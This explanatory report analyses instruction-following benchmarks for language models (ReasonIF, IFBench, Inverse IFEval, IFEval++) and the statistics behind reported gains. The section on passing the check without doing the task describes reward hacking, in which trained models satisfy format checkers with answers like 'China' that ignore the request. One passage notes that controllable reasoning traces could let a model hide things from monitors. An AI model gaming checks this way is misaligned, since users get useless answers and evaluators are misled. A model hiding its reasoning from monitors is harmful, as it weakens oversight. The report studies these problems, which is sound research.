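Kwon and colleagues finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples in which the reasoning trace followed an instruction from one of the six categories. The questions came from a different collection than the test questions. The score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, or from about 33 passes in 300 to about 81.

The category sizes show where many of the new passes came from:

| Category | Items | Rate before | Rate after | Extra passes |
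|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 43 | 0 | 0.35 | about 15 |
| Disclaimer | 49 | 0 | 0.14 | about 7 |
| JSON | 47 | 0 | 0.09 | about 4 |
| Language, commas and word limit together | 161 | about 0.20 | about 0.34 | about 22 |
| All | 300 | 0.11 | 0.27 | about 48 |

The last two rows are approximate because the published totals have only two decimals. The net gain could be from 46 to 50 passes. The 22 passes in the combined row are also a net figure. Word-limit results got worse, so language and commas together must have gained more than 22.

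Capital letters accounted for almost a third of the gain, while JSON, which a programmer is much more likely to need, accounted for about a twelfth. Kwon and colleagues concede that the capital-letter and comma rules are less realistic than the others, but they included both as tests of control. The same 0.16 rise would be much more useful to some users if the gains for capital letters and JSON were swapped.

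Word limits were the exception in other models too. Nishimura-Gasparian finetuned four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on 240 examples each and found at least a small improvement on every kind of ReasonIF instruction except the word limit. The fall that Kwon and colleagues saw may be partly due to their training data. Only 72% of the example traces for word limits met their instruction, compared with between 93% and 100% in the other five categories. The rate could also have fallen without any change in obedience. A rate near 20% mostly reflects how long a model's traces are, so training that made them a little longer would lower it.

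Kwon and colleagues then continued training with another 715 examples to see whether it would help. The word-limit rate rose to 0.38, above its level before any finetuning, and the total reached 0.44. The 0.38 is higher than the 0.20 expected from ignoring the limit, but the 0.20 applies to traces from GPT-OSS-120B before finetuning. If the extra training shortened all of the model's traces, more of them would pass by accident. Running the finetuned model without word limits and counting how many of its traces were still short enough would show whether this happened.

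### Four ways to describe the same rise

The two scores support several descriptions, all of them correct:

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain | 0.27 / 0.11 | 2.5 times the old score |
| Absolute gain | 0.27 − 0.11 | 16 points |
| Reduction in failures | (0.89 − 0.73) / 0.89 | 18% fewer failures |
| Failures that remain | 1 − 0.27 | 73 in every 100 outputs |

The relative gain sounds the most impressive because the starting score was so low. A model that went from 0.80 to 0.96 would gain the same 16 points, but its score would be only 1.2 times the old one. Yet it would eliminate 80% of its failures, while GPT-OSS-20B eliminated 18%. For anyone who has to deal with the failures, the rise from 0.80 to 0.96 is far more valuable, even though its relative gain is smaller.

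The floor makes the relative gain even less useful, because a small change in an uncertain estimate of the floor changes the gain a lot. With a floor of 0.082, the score above the floor rose from 0.028 to 0.188, which is nearly seven times as much. With a floor of 0.10, it would be 17 times as much. The absolute gain is 16 points whatever the floor is, as long as finetuning didn't change the floor.

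The 16-point gain is useful for comparing ways to train a model, perhaps along with what it took to achieve. For someone about to use the finetuned model, the more relevant figure is the 73 failures in 100, because the old model's score doesn't affect how often the new one will fail.

### How solid the rise is

The rise is well outside sampling error. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of 300 items, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 10 to 22 points.

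The evidence for individual categories is much weaker. The JSON rate of 0.09 comes from about 4 passes in 47, with a Wilson interval of 0.03 to 0.20. If finetuning had been equally likely to fix an item or break one, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The six untrained models together failed all 282 of their attempts at JSON in traces, which is further evidence that the improvement is real. But four passes are too few to tell whether the finetuned model produces JSON one time in thirty or one time in five. The interval for capital letters is 0.22 to 0.50, and for disclaimers it is 0.07 to 0.27.

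These intervals cover only the choice of test items, but chance also affects training, so another run on the same examples could produce a somewhat different model. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* by training Qwen3-32B three times with each of several methods. With four of the methods, the capital-letters rate had a standard deviation of only 1 to 3 points across the runs. With a form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole outputs for passing the check, the rate averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 29 points. Kwon and colleagues report one run of each length, so their intervals should in principle be wider, though it is hard to guess by how much.

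### What the gain cost

Accuracy on the questions fell from 0.77 to 0.73 after the first 238 examples, or about 12 fewer correct answers in 300. Kwon and colleagues describe this as maintaining accuracy with a slight drop. If the two figures came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the change would run from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 11, so a real loss is likely but not certain.

After training on the other 715 examples, the model's accuracy was 0.68, 9 points below its starting level. That drop is harder to explain by chance, and Kwon and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to its training examples. Over the whole experiment, the model followed about 99 more instructions and gave about 27 fewer correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about the form of the trace.

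Most users want an output that is correct and follows the instructions, but the two separate scores only loosely limit the share of outputs that do both. With an instruction-following score of 0.27 and an accuracy of 0.73, that share could be anything from 0 to 0.27. With scores of 0.44 and 0.68, it could be anything from 0.12 to 0.44.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, used this combined measure on ReasonIF and a similar test called MathIF. They trained models by reinforcement learning on either mathematics or instruction following. Gains in either skill carried over only partly into outputs that gave the correct answer and followed the instructions. Their experiment used different models and a different type of training, so it doesn't give a number for GPT-OSS-20B, but it is a good reason not to assume that all 48 extra passes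 came with correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also found that a model's average success rate can rise while it fails every time on more prompts. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, its average success rate on IFEval prompts rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 tries fell by 9.8 points. The model began to succeed every time on many prompts where it had sometimes succeeded, and it stopped succeeding at all on many others. We can't tell from ReasonIF's average of 0.27 whether finetuning had a similar effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

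### What the researchers claim

Kwon and colleagues call the rise measurable progress that leaves ample room for improvement. They say they don't claim to have solved the problem, and they offer the experiment as initial evidence that finetuning is a promising direction. They suggest that the scores are low because developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers and give little attention to the traces.

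The test is narrow, as they acknowledge. It has one easily checked instruction per question, mainly in mathematics and science, in an ordinary chat.

The ReasonIF paper assumes that obedience in traces is desirable because it would let users control the reasoning and make traces easier to check by program. But a rise in the score is not good for every purpose. As OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains, developers who rely on reading traces to catch bad behaviour prefer this score to stay low, since a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to hide things in it.

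### Giving the model a second attempt

Besides finetuning, Kwon and colleagues tried checking each trace and, if it broke the instruction, telling the model so and letting it answer again. The score rose by an average of 16.6 points across the six models, and by 23.7 points for DeepSeek-R1, but every model stayed under 45%.

The average gain is almost the same as the gain from finetuning GPT-OSS-20B, but it measures something else. A model kept its pass if its first trace obeyed the instruction, and only failures got a second try, so the score could not fall. The final score is the share of items that a model passes within two attempts, with an outside checker deciding whether the second is needed.

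Some of the gain would have appeared without any feedback. Suppose a model has a chance $p_i$ of passing item $i$, and two attempts are independent. Trying again after a failure then raises the expected score by the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. For an average score of 0.156, this increase can't exceed 0.156 × 0.844, or 13.2 points, and reaches that only if every item is equally hard. Some categories had a rate of zero, where retrying without feedback adds nothing, so retrying probably contributed much less. Because the experiment compares two attempts with one, it can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of another try.

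Kwon and colleagues warn that on the second attempt, models often reason about the conversation so far instead of working through the question from the beginning. Their traces get shorter, which makes them more likely to meet a word limit, and the gains were especially large in that category. If a model's word-limit rate went from 20% to 100% and nothing else changed, its total would rise by 14 points. Shorter traces could therefore produce most of a 16.6-point gain without the model getting any better at following instructions, although the actual share was probably lower. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a high score after two attempts doesn't necessarily mean better performance.

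Accuracy also improved on the second attempt, although the feedback included nothing about the answer. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasoning may have helped, but they didn't investigate this possibility.

The outside checker may be the most important part of this arrangement. Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B to use its reasoning to draft a response, check the draft against the instruction, and revise it if necessary. On IFEval, 631 of the model's first drafts broke an instruction. It noticed and revised only 18% of them, and 62% of those revisions succeeded. That means it repaired about one bad draft in nine. The model usually fixed the problems it noticed, so a program that detects failures helps more than asking the model to double-check.

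### Harder questions, lower scores

Kwon and colleagues also report that models follow instructions less well when the questions are harder. For each model, they correlated accuracy with trace score across the five question collections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the trace score rises with accuracy in an exact straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The six correlations ranged from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for GPT-OSS-20B, with an average of 0.784.

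Each of these high correlations is calculated from only five points. With five points, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation above 0.878 or below −0.878 about one time in twenty. Only GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (0.928) exceed that threshold. A correlation of 0.784 on five points has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to nearly 1. The correlation has the same sign in all six models, which adds some support, but the models answered the same questions with the same instructions, so they don't count as six independent results.

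The mix of instructions could also produce part of the pattern. Kwon and colleagues assigned instructions at random, which balances the collections on average, but each collection has only about ten items per category. DeepSeek-R1 passed every language item and no JSON item. If chance had given GSM8K three more language items and three fewer JSON items, DeepSeek-R1's score there would have been almost 6 points higher, regardless of the questions' difficulty.

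Length is another possible explanation, since harder questions lead to longer traces, and a longer trace has more places for a stray comma. Kwon and colleagues recalculated the correlations with the length of the reasoning held constant. All the correlations stayed positive, which the researchers take as support for their claim. However, Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.863 to 0.335 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.387 to 0.101, so for these two models, length seems to account for much of the relationship. Controlling for length made no difference for GPT-OSS-20B (0.990). Nishimura-Gasparian's results also suggest that length matters in some way: both GPT-OSS models followed instructions less often at higher settings for reasoning effort, and this mostly remained true after finetuning.

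Difficulty seems to affect main responses as well. Qwen3-235B's main-response score was 69.8 points higher than its trace score on GSM8K but only 26.2 points higher on the much harder AIME, so its main-response score fell by 43.6 points more than its trace score did. One possible cause is the cap of 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per output, since a model that uses them all on its trace has no room for a main response.

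The direction of the effect is plausible, and the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is fairly good. The finetuned model should therefore score below 0.27 on problems like those in the AIME and above 0.27 on simple arithmetic, but five collections are too few to say by how much.

### Much higher scores since

By late 2026, the best result on ReasonIF was far above 0.27. Yakovleva and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B, which scored 13%. Finetuning on full traces, the method in their study closest to Kwon and colleagues' approach, raised the score to 40%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 64%. Their own method, which trains the model only on short corrections to its mistakes, reached 97%, with 1,800 outputs from each of three training runs.

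At 97%, all four descriptions indicate a large improvement, whereas at 0.27 they give different impressions. The score is more than seven times the old one and 84 points higher, about 97% of the failures are gone, and 3 in 100 responses still fail. The model also kept most of its ability in mathematics. With the reasoning instructions removed, its accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems was 59%, compared with 61% before training.

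Yakovleva and colleagues then gave the same model three kinds of reasoning instruction that weren't in its training: to include a draft answer between two tags, to arrange its reasoning under fixed headings, and to compare two approaches before choosing. The model followed 34% of these, up from 2% before training. Another version of their method scored lower on ReasonIF, at 87%, but followed 68% of the unfamiliar instructions. Anyone choosing between the two versions by ReasonIF score would have picked the one that followed half as many unfamiliar instructions.

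## IFBench and training on the tested kinds of instruction

Developers can use a checker to train a model as well as to test it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that passed. This quickly raises scores on the kinds of instruction in the training data, but scores on other kinds may rise much less.

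### How the reward works

A training prompt combines a request, such as "write a recipe for tiramisu", with one or more instructions. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt with $m$ instructions is the share that it obeys:

$$r(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(x_j^{\text{inst}}, \hat{y})$$

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per prompt and trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a prompt has one instruction, obeying it earns a reward of 1, and four of the 16 answers obey it. The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO makes the four passing answers more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt about following the instruction. The reward doesn't depend on whether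 the answer does the rest of what the prompt asks, such as giving a recipe.

Checking responses with a program costs almost nothing, so a developer can generate as many training prompts as the budget allows, including prompts with IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes building training data this way. A model may then score high on IFEval only because it has practised those 25 kinds.

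### Fifty-eight new kinds of instruction

Pyatkin and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, released IFBench in July 2025 to test models on kinds of instruction that they hadn't practised. It has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of instruction, which came from users' suggestions and from the researchers. Most prompts join a real user's request, from a part of the WildChat collection that nobody had released, to one or two of the new instructions. People checked that each pair made sense together. Three of the instructions are:

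- keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions;
- start each word with the next letter of the alphabet, going back to A after Z;
- write every Nth word in French.

Like IFEval, IFBench has strict and loose scores. In 2025, many leading models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026), which proposes another training method, reports that GPT-4.1 had strict prompt-level scores of 87.8 on IFEval and 38.7 on IFBench.

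Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove this by itself, because IFBench is also harder by design. Even a model trained for neither test would probably be better at avoiding commas (an IFEval instruction) than at alternating words with odd and even numbers of syllables (an IFBench instruction).

The better evidence comes from an experiment that trained and tested models on the same kinds of instruction but with different numbers in them. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

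### Scores before and after training

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 kinds of instruction, called IFTrain, and added the 25 from IFEval. They attached these to requests from a public dataset, usually making 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. They trained both base models and models that already worked as assistants. The base models have no scores from before training because they had no chat format.

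| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (assistant) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (assistant) | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 (assistant) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 (base) | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

Training clearly made the models better at following the kinds of instruction they had practised, and some of the gain carried over to IFBench. Tülu gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, where a gain that size on 300 prompts is well outside sampling error. But training removed only 26% of Tülu's failures on IFBench, compared with 59% on IFEval.

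Some of the carry-over is also between similar instructions. IFTrain includes an instruction to write a palindrome, and IFBench includes one to write ten. Both include instructions to copy a span of text, identified by character position in IFTrain and by word position in IFBench. One instruction, to put a given word at a given position in a given sentence, is on both lists. Some similarity is natural, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to cover skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting. The IFBench gains therefore show transfer to new variants of practised skills, and probably overstate transfer to unrelated ones.

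### What helped the gains carry over

Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on more kinds of instruction, and more varied ones, improved results on unfamiliar kinds. Adding more of IFEval's kinds to IFTrain raised IFEval scores but affected IFBench scores much less.

Putting several instructions in each training prompt also helped. Training with up to five or six gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ordinary IFBench score rose from 45.9 to 54.8 when the training mix included conversations where the user gets an answer and then asks for a rewrite that obeys an instruction.

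Base models ended up scoring higher than assistants on IFBench in all three model families. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the prompt format, which had these models reason before answering. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The choice of training algorithm seems to have mattered less for transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, using the same prompts and starting model. GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval (89.65 to 79.67) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), a difference of about four prompts. GRPO would look much better for teaching instruction following in general if judged by IFEval alone.

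### Passing the check without doing the task

Many of the trained models' answers follow the instruction attached to a request but don't address the request itself. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, with instructions about length, keywords and highlighting. The model's answer repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions the price.

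After training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its results on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so it seems to have become less helpful, not less knowledgeable. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was more extreme, scoring 53.7 on IFBench after training, above GPT-4.1, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on school arithmetic. Pyatkin and colleagues explain that it had never had the usual training as an assistant. Its scores show that a model can do well on IFBench without being of much use for anything else.

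Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, saw the same problem in a separate training run at AI21 Labs. Training on IFTrain raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score from 0.270 to 0.430. The median answer on held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about the Chinese revolution of 1911 that used no word more than four times. The model answered only "China" and got full marks. That answer would also satisfy IFBench's instructions to use only words with a prime number of letters and to include a consonant cluster in every word.

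The most detailed measurements come from Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained five model configurations on the kinds of instruction in IFTrain and IFEval, then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each IFBench answer from 1 to 10 on how well it handled the request. The average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

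Some loss of quality is reasonable when an instruction is restrictive. An explanation of photosynthesis will suffer if its words must start with successive letters of the alphabet, so an answer that obeys may deserve a lower rating than one that doesn't. But this can't explain the whole fall in ratings. On prompts where a model passed the check both before and after training, ratings dropped by an average of 1.26 points, so the models had been giving better answers under the same instructions before training.

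The problem affects frontier models as well as small experimental ones. Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to have lower quality ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 on average. When asked to include exactly five numbers as well, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts this answer as a success, but its average rating was 2.00.

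### Keeping the request in the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the instructions and $y$ the answer. Then

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the answer fits the instructions, which the checker approximates. The second measures how likely the answer would be if the user had made only the request. A checker-based reward leaves out this term, so it doesn't account for how unlikely "China" is as a reply to a request for a chapter of history. The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

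Adding the second term directly to the reward creates a new problem, because repetitive text is also very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their method, CALIF, instead sets a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the instructions and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, normally become the lower and upper limits. During training:

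- an answer between the limits gets a small bonus if it obeys at least one instruction;
- an answer below the lower limit gets only the checker's reward;
- an answer above the upper limit gets nothing.

CALIF raised the average IFBench score by 7.7 points, to 34.64, and the average quality rating rose slightly, to 4.59. This is good evidence that training on checkable instructions can produce a real improvement without making answers worse, though the gain was smaller than the 18 points from the checker's reward alone.

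Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier tried adding a second model to the reward to score general answer quality. With this reward, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5, but only 30 on IFBench, keeping about a quarter of its 19-point gain. In both experiments, more than half of the IFBench gain disappeared when the reward also covered answer quality.

Broader tests show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues made 45 comparisons between trained and untrained models on three benchmarks that grade an answer's content as well as its form. Training on the checker alone improved the result in 14 of them, including nine from the two configurations that reason before answering. CALIF improved it in 40.

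Rewarding content doesn't guarantee transfer to other tests either. Goldstein and colleagues built a training set, LIFT-Train, that attaches instructions to sections of a document and also rewards the required content. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 39.9 points on their matching benchmark but by only 0.8 on IFBench. IFTrain, which resembles IFBench, added 16 points on IFBench and 2.8 on their benchmark.

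### IFBench in late 2026

In November 2026, Grok 4.3 at its medium setting had the highest score, 83.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a page of results from the company's own runs. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both had 82.9%. With 300 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for a score of 83.3% is about 79% to 87%, so these three scores are too close to rank the models reliably. Versions of the test also differ slightly. For example, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, uses 294 tasks and averages four runs.

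IFBench scores are therefore rising as IFEval scores did, but they haven't reached the same level. The best model still fails about one prompt in six, compared with roughly one in 29 for Sarvam-105B on IFEval. Small models have improved quickly too. LFM3-1.7B scores 73.03, far above GPT-4.1's score.

A model's IFBench score can't show whether its developers trained it on the benchmark's 58 kinds of instruction, because a model with more general skill could get the same score. Training on them would be easy, since Ai2 published the code, including the checkers. Developers also have a reason to do it because, according to Ai2, Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models.

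Close relatives of the 58 kinds have entered training data through IFTrain. In Goldstein and colleagues' training run, at least two of the validation prompts contain instructions from IFBench's test list, namely the limit on repeated words and a request for nested quotation marks. The model didn't train on those prompts, but a developer who chose training settings by the results on them would be tuning the model to part of the test. In July 2025, IFBench was strong evidence of how well a model followed unfamiliar instructions. It is now weaker evidence for any model whose training data isn't public.

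### Instructions that go against trained habits

A different way to test transfer is to ask for things that training normally discourages. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, first listed the habits that developers usually teach, such as giving correct answers, commenting code and using tidy formatting. They then reversed them to make eight kinds of instruction, including:

- give a deliberately wrong answer;
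- write code without comments;
- put deliberate flaws in a text;
- give advice with no bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

The test has 1,012 questions in 23 subjects, half in Chinese and half in English. Programs can't check most of these instructions, so judge models do it. Zhang and colleagues chose a judge for each kind of instruction and adjusted its prompts until the judges' accuracy against human experts rose from 88% to 98%.

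OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.66 on the English questions. GPT-4.1 scored 50.33, compared with the strict 87.8 on IFEval that *STAIF* reports. The two tests use different checkers, so the 37-point gap isn't an exact measure of lost obedience, but it is too large to put down to scoring alone. The rankings changed as well:

| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on Inverse IFEval | Inverse IFEval score (English) |
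|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 1 | 1 | 75.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 70.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 | 64.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5 | 13 | 40.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10 | 8 | 54.22 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 12 | 6 | 62.22 |

(The ranks come from Zhang and colleagues' chart. Their text puts Qwen3-235B-Instruct 15th on Inverse IFEval.)

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to habits learned in finetuning. Results for the two Qwen3-235B models suggest that reasoning matters too. The version that answers immediately ranks five places above the version that reasons first on IFEval, but five places below it on Inverse IFEval. Both versions were finetuned, so finetuning alone can't explain the reversal. A model that reasons first can draft an answer in its usual style and correct it before replying.

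The averages again hide large differences between kinds of instruction. On the English questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.96 for writing code without comments but 32.62 for giving deliberately wrong answers. Claude 4 Opus, with thinking on, scored 90.32 for giving deliberately wrong answers but 29.63 for correcting faulty questions. A low score doesn't always indicate a defect, since a developer may have good reasons to train a model not to give false answers.

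Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice, and compare them to IQ test questions. *Harness-IF* uses rules for coding agents, which gives a better idea of the effect in ordinary work. Scores on the rules that opposed a model's defaults were between 3.6 and 7.4 points lower than overall scores. A team whose rules mostly go against those defaults should expect results several points below the overall score.

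## IFEval++ and small changes to the prompt

IFEval++ keeps the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval and makes small changes to the prompts, whereas IFBench and Inverse IFEval test new kinds of instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFEval++ to test whether a model that follows one request also follows slightly different versions of it. The team, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, released the benchmark in December 2025 and published the paper at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026.

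The work on IFEval++ began with a pilot on word limits. The pilot used 48 IFEval prompts that set a length, each turned into a template and filled in with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, combined with "at least", "at most" and "around". This gave 76 × 3 × 48 = 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. Many prompts that the model passed with "at most 600" words failed with "at most 610". The new limit can't be harder to meet, because any answer that fits within 600 words also fits within 610, so the model must have written a different answer that was too long. Results with "around" were the least stable, and the larger Qwen3-32B had the same problem.

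### Ten variants of each prompt

IFEval++ has 541 cases, one for each IFEval prompt. A case consists of ten variants: the original and nine new prompts that a language model wrote, three by each of three methods. One of Dong and colleagues' examples starts from a request for a blog post about sleeping well:

| Variant | What the prompt asks for | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post of at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
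| Rephrasing | The same post, in different wording | At least 400 words |
| Extra instruction | The same post, as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed number | The same post, with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

The extra instruction is a distractor. It should be compatible with the original instructions, and the checker doesn't test for it. Some instructions, such as using JSON, have no number to change, so the third method changes the task instead.

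The measure is *reliable@k*, the share of cases in which a model passes all $k$ variants. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the output for variant $j$ of case $i$ obeys every instruction under IFEval's strict check, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ cases,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

A single 0 makes the product 0. With $k = 1$, only the original prompt counts, so the measure is the ordinary strict prompt-level rate.

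### Removing faulty variants

Some automatically written prompts are bad, and reliable@10 is very sensitive to them. If 1% of the new variants were impossible to satisfy, about 8.6% of cases would contain at least one, and no model could pass those cases.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to filter out faulty variants. Its prompt included the code for IFEval's checks, so that it could compare each variant's instructions with what the code would accept. They tuned the filter to flag anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some good variants, and kept generating until each case had enough that passed. To test the filter, they had the model that wrote the variants insert errors on purpose. The filter caught 898 of 900 faulty prompts during development and 2,997 of 3,000 in a further test. Deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, so the real miss rate could be higher.

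GPT-5's results are some independent evidence that the variants are valid. It passed all ten variants in 424 cases, so every prompt in those cases is possible to satisfy. The other 117 cases could still contain faulty variants.

The researchers also found faults in IFEval itself and list 49 of its 541 prompts that they revised. In 29 of these, they only specified that the response should be in English, which the letter-case checks assume. Other faults were more serious. Five prompts contradicted their own checker, such as one that asked for the letter "o" at least six times when the checker required fewer than six. Another six were impossible to satisfy, for example because the model had to repeat a request containing commas without using any commas.

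A model that followed every original IFEval prompt exactly would therefore fail about 11 strict checks and score about 98%. For the highest-scoring models, those 11 could be a large share of all failures. Sarvam-105B failed an average of about 19 prompts, and if the company used the original set, up to 11 of those failures may be due to errors in the test.

### Results for 46 models

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. The middle columns of this table give reliable@4 for the original prompt plus the three variants made by one method:

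| Model | Original only (%) | With rephrasings (%) | With extra instructions (%) | With changed numbers or tasks (%) | All ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
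| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5's score fell by 17.5 points, or 18.3% of its original score, the smallest relative drop of the 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, at 61.8%. But GPT-5's failures grew by a larger factor than Qwen3-0.6B's. GPT-5 failed 22 of the original prompts, and it failed at least one variant in 117 cases, about five times as many. For Qwen3-0.6B, the number rose from 227 to 421, less than double.

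The rankings changed too. Gemma-3-27B tied for 17th among the open models on the original prompts but came 7th on reliable@10. Only 2.2 points, or 12 cases, separate the open models in 2nd to 8th place on reliable@10, so the jump is less impressive than it sounds. Llama-3.3-70B better shows what the new measure adds. Two other open models scored 91.3% on the original prompts, less than a point behind it, but were almost eight points behind on reliable@10. Sampling error would not normally produce a gap that large with 541 cases.

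Model size doesn't explain these differences well. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model with the same number of parameters as Llama-3.3-70B, scored 57.1% on reliable@10. Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-32B on reliable@10, although it scored lower on the original prompts.

Text outside the user's request can also affect reliability. When Dong and colleagues added a description of the user, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), reliable@10 fell by up to 8.2%. A system prompt that described the model as highly skilled at following instructions didn't help.

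### Failures gather in the same cases

Suppose the ten variants were independent tests, each with the pass rate of the original prompts. GPT-5 would pass all ten with a probability of

$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66$$

It actually passed all ten in 78.4% of cases, 68 cases more than independence predicts. For weaker models, the difference is much larger:

| Model | All ten, if independent (%) | All ten, observed (%) |
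|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 | 22.2 |

If failures were independent, Qwen3-0.6B would pass every variant in only two or three cases. It did so in 120, so its failures must be concentrated in the same cases. A model that fails one variant of a request is more likely to fail the others.

GPT-5's failures all fall within 117 of the 541 cases, and it passed every prompt in the other 424. If it failed about 4.1% of all 5,410 prompts, as it did with the originals, it had about 220 failures, which means it failed about 19% of the time in those 117 cases. The overall pass rate of 95.9% describes neither group well, and a user whose request belongs to one of the 117 cases can't reliably avoid failure by rewording it.

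The effect is easiest to see within a single kind of instruction. On instructions to write entirely in capital letters, Dong and colleagues report 80.4% accuracy for GPT-5 and a reliable@10 of 44.0%. These figures match 201 passes in 250 outputs and 11 of 25 cases where all ten variants passed, so the accuracy seems to be an average over all ten variants. The 49 failures would then all fall in the other 14 cases, where GPT-5 failed about one output in three. If the failures had been independent, all ten variants would have passed in only about three of the 25 cases.

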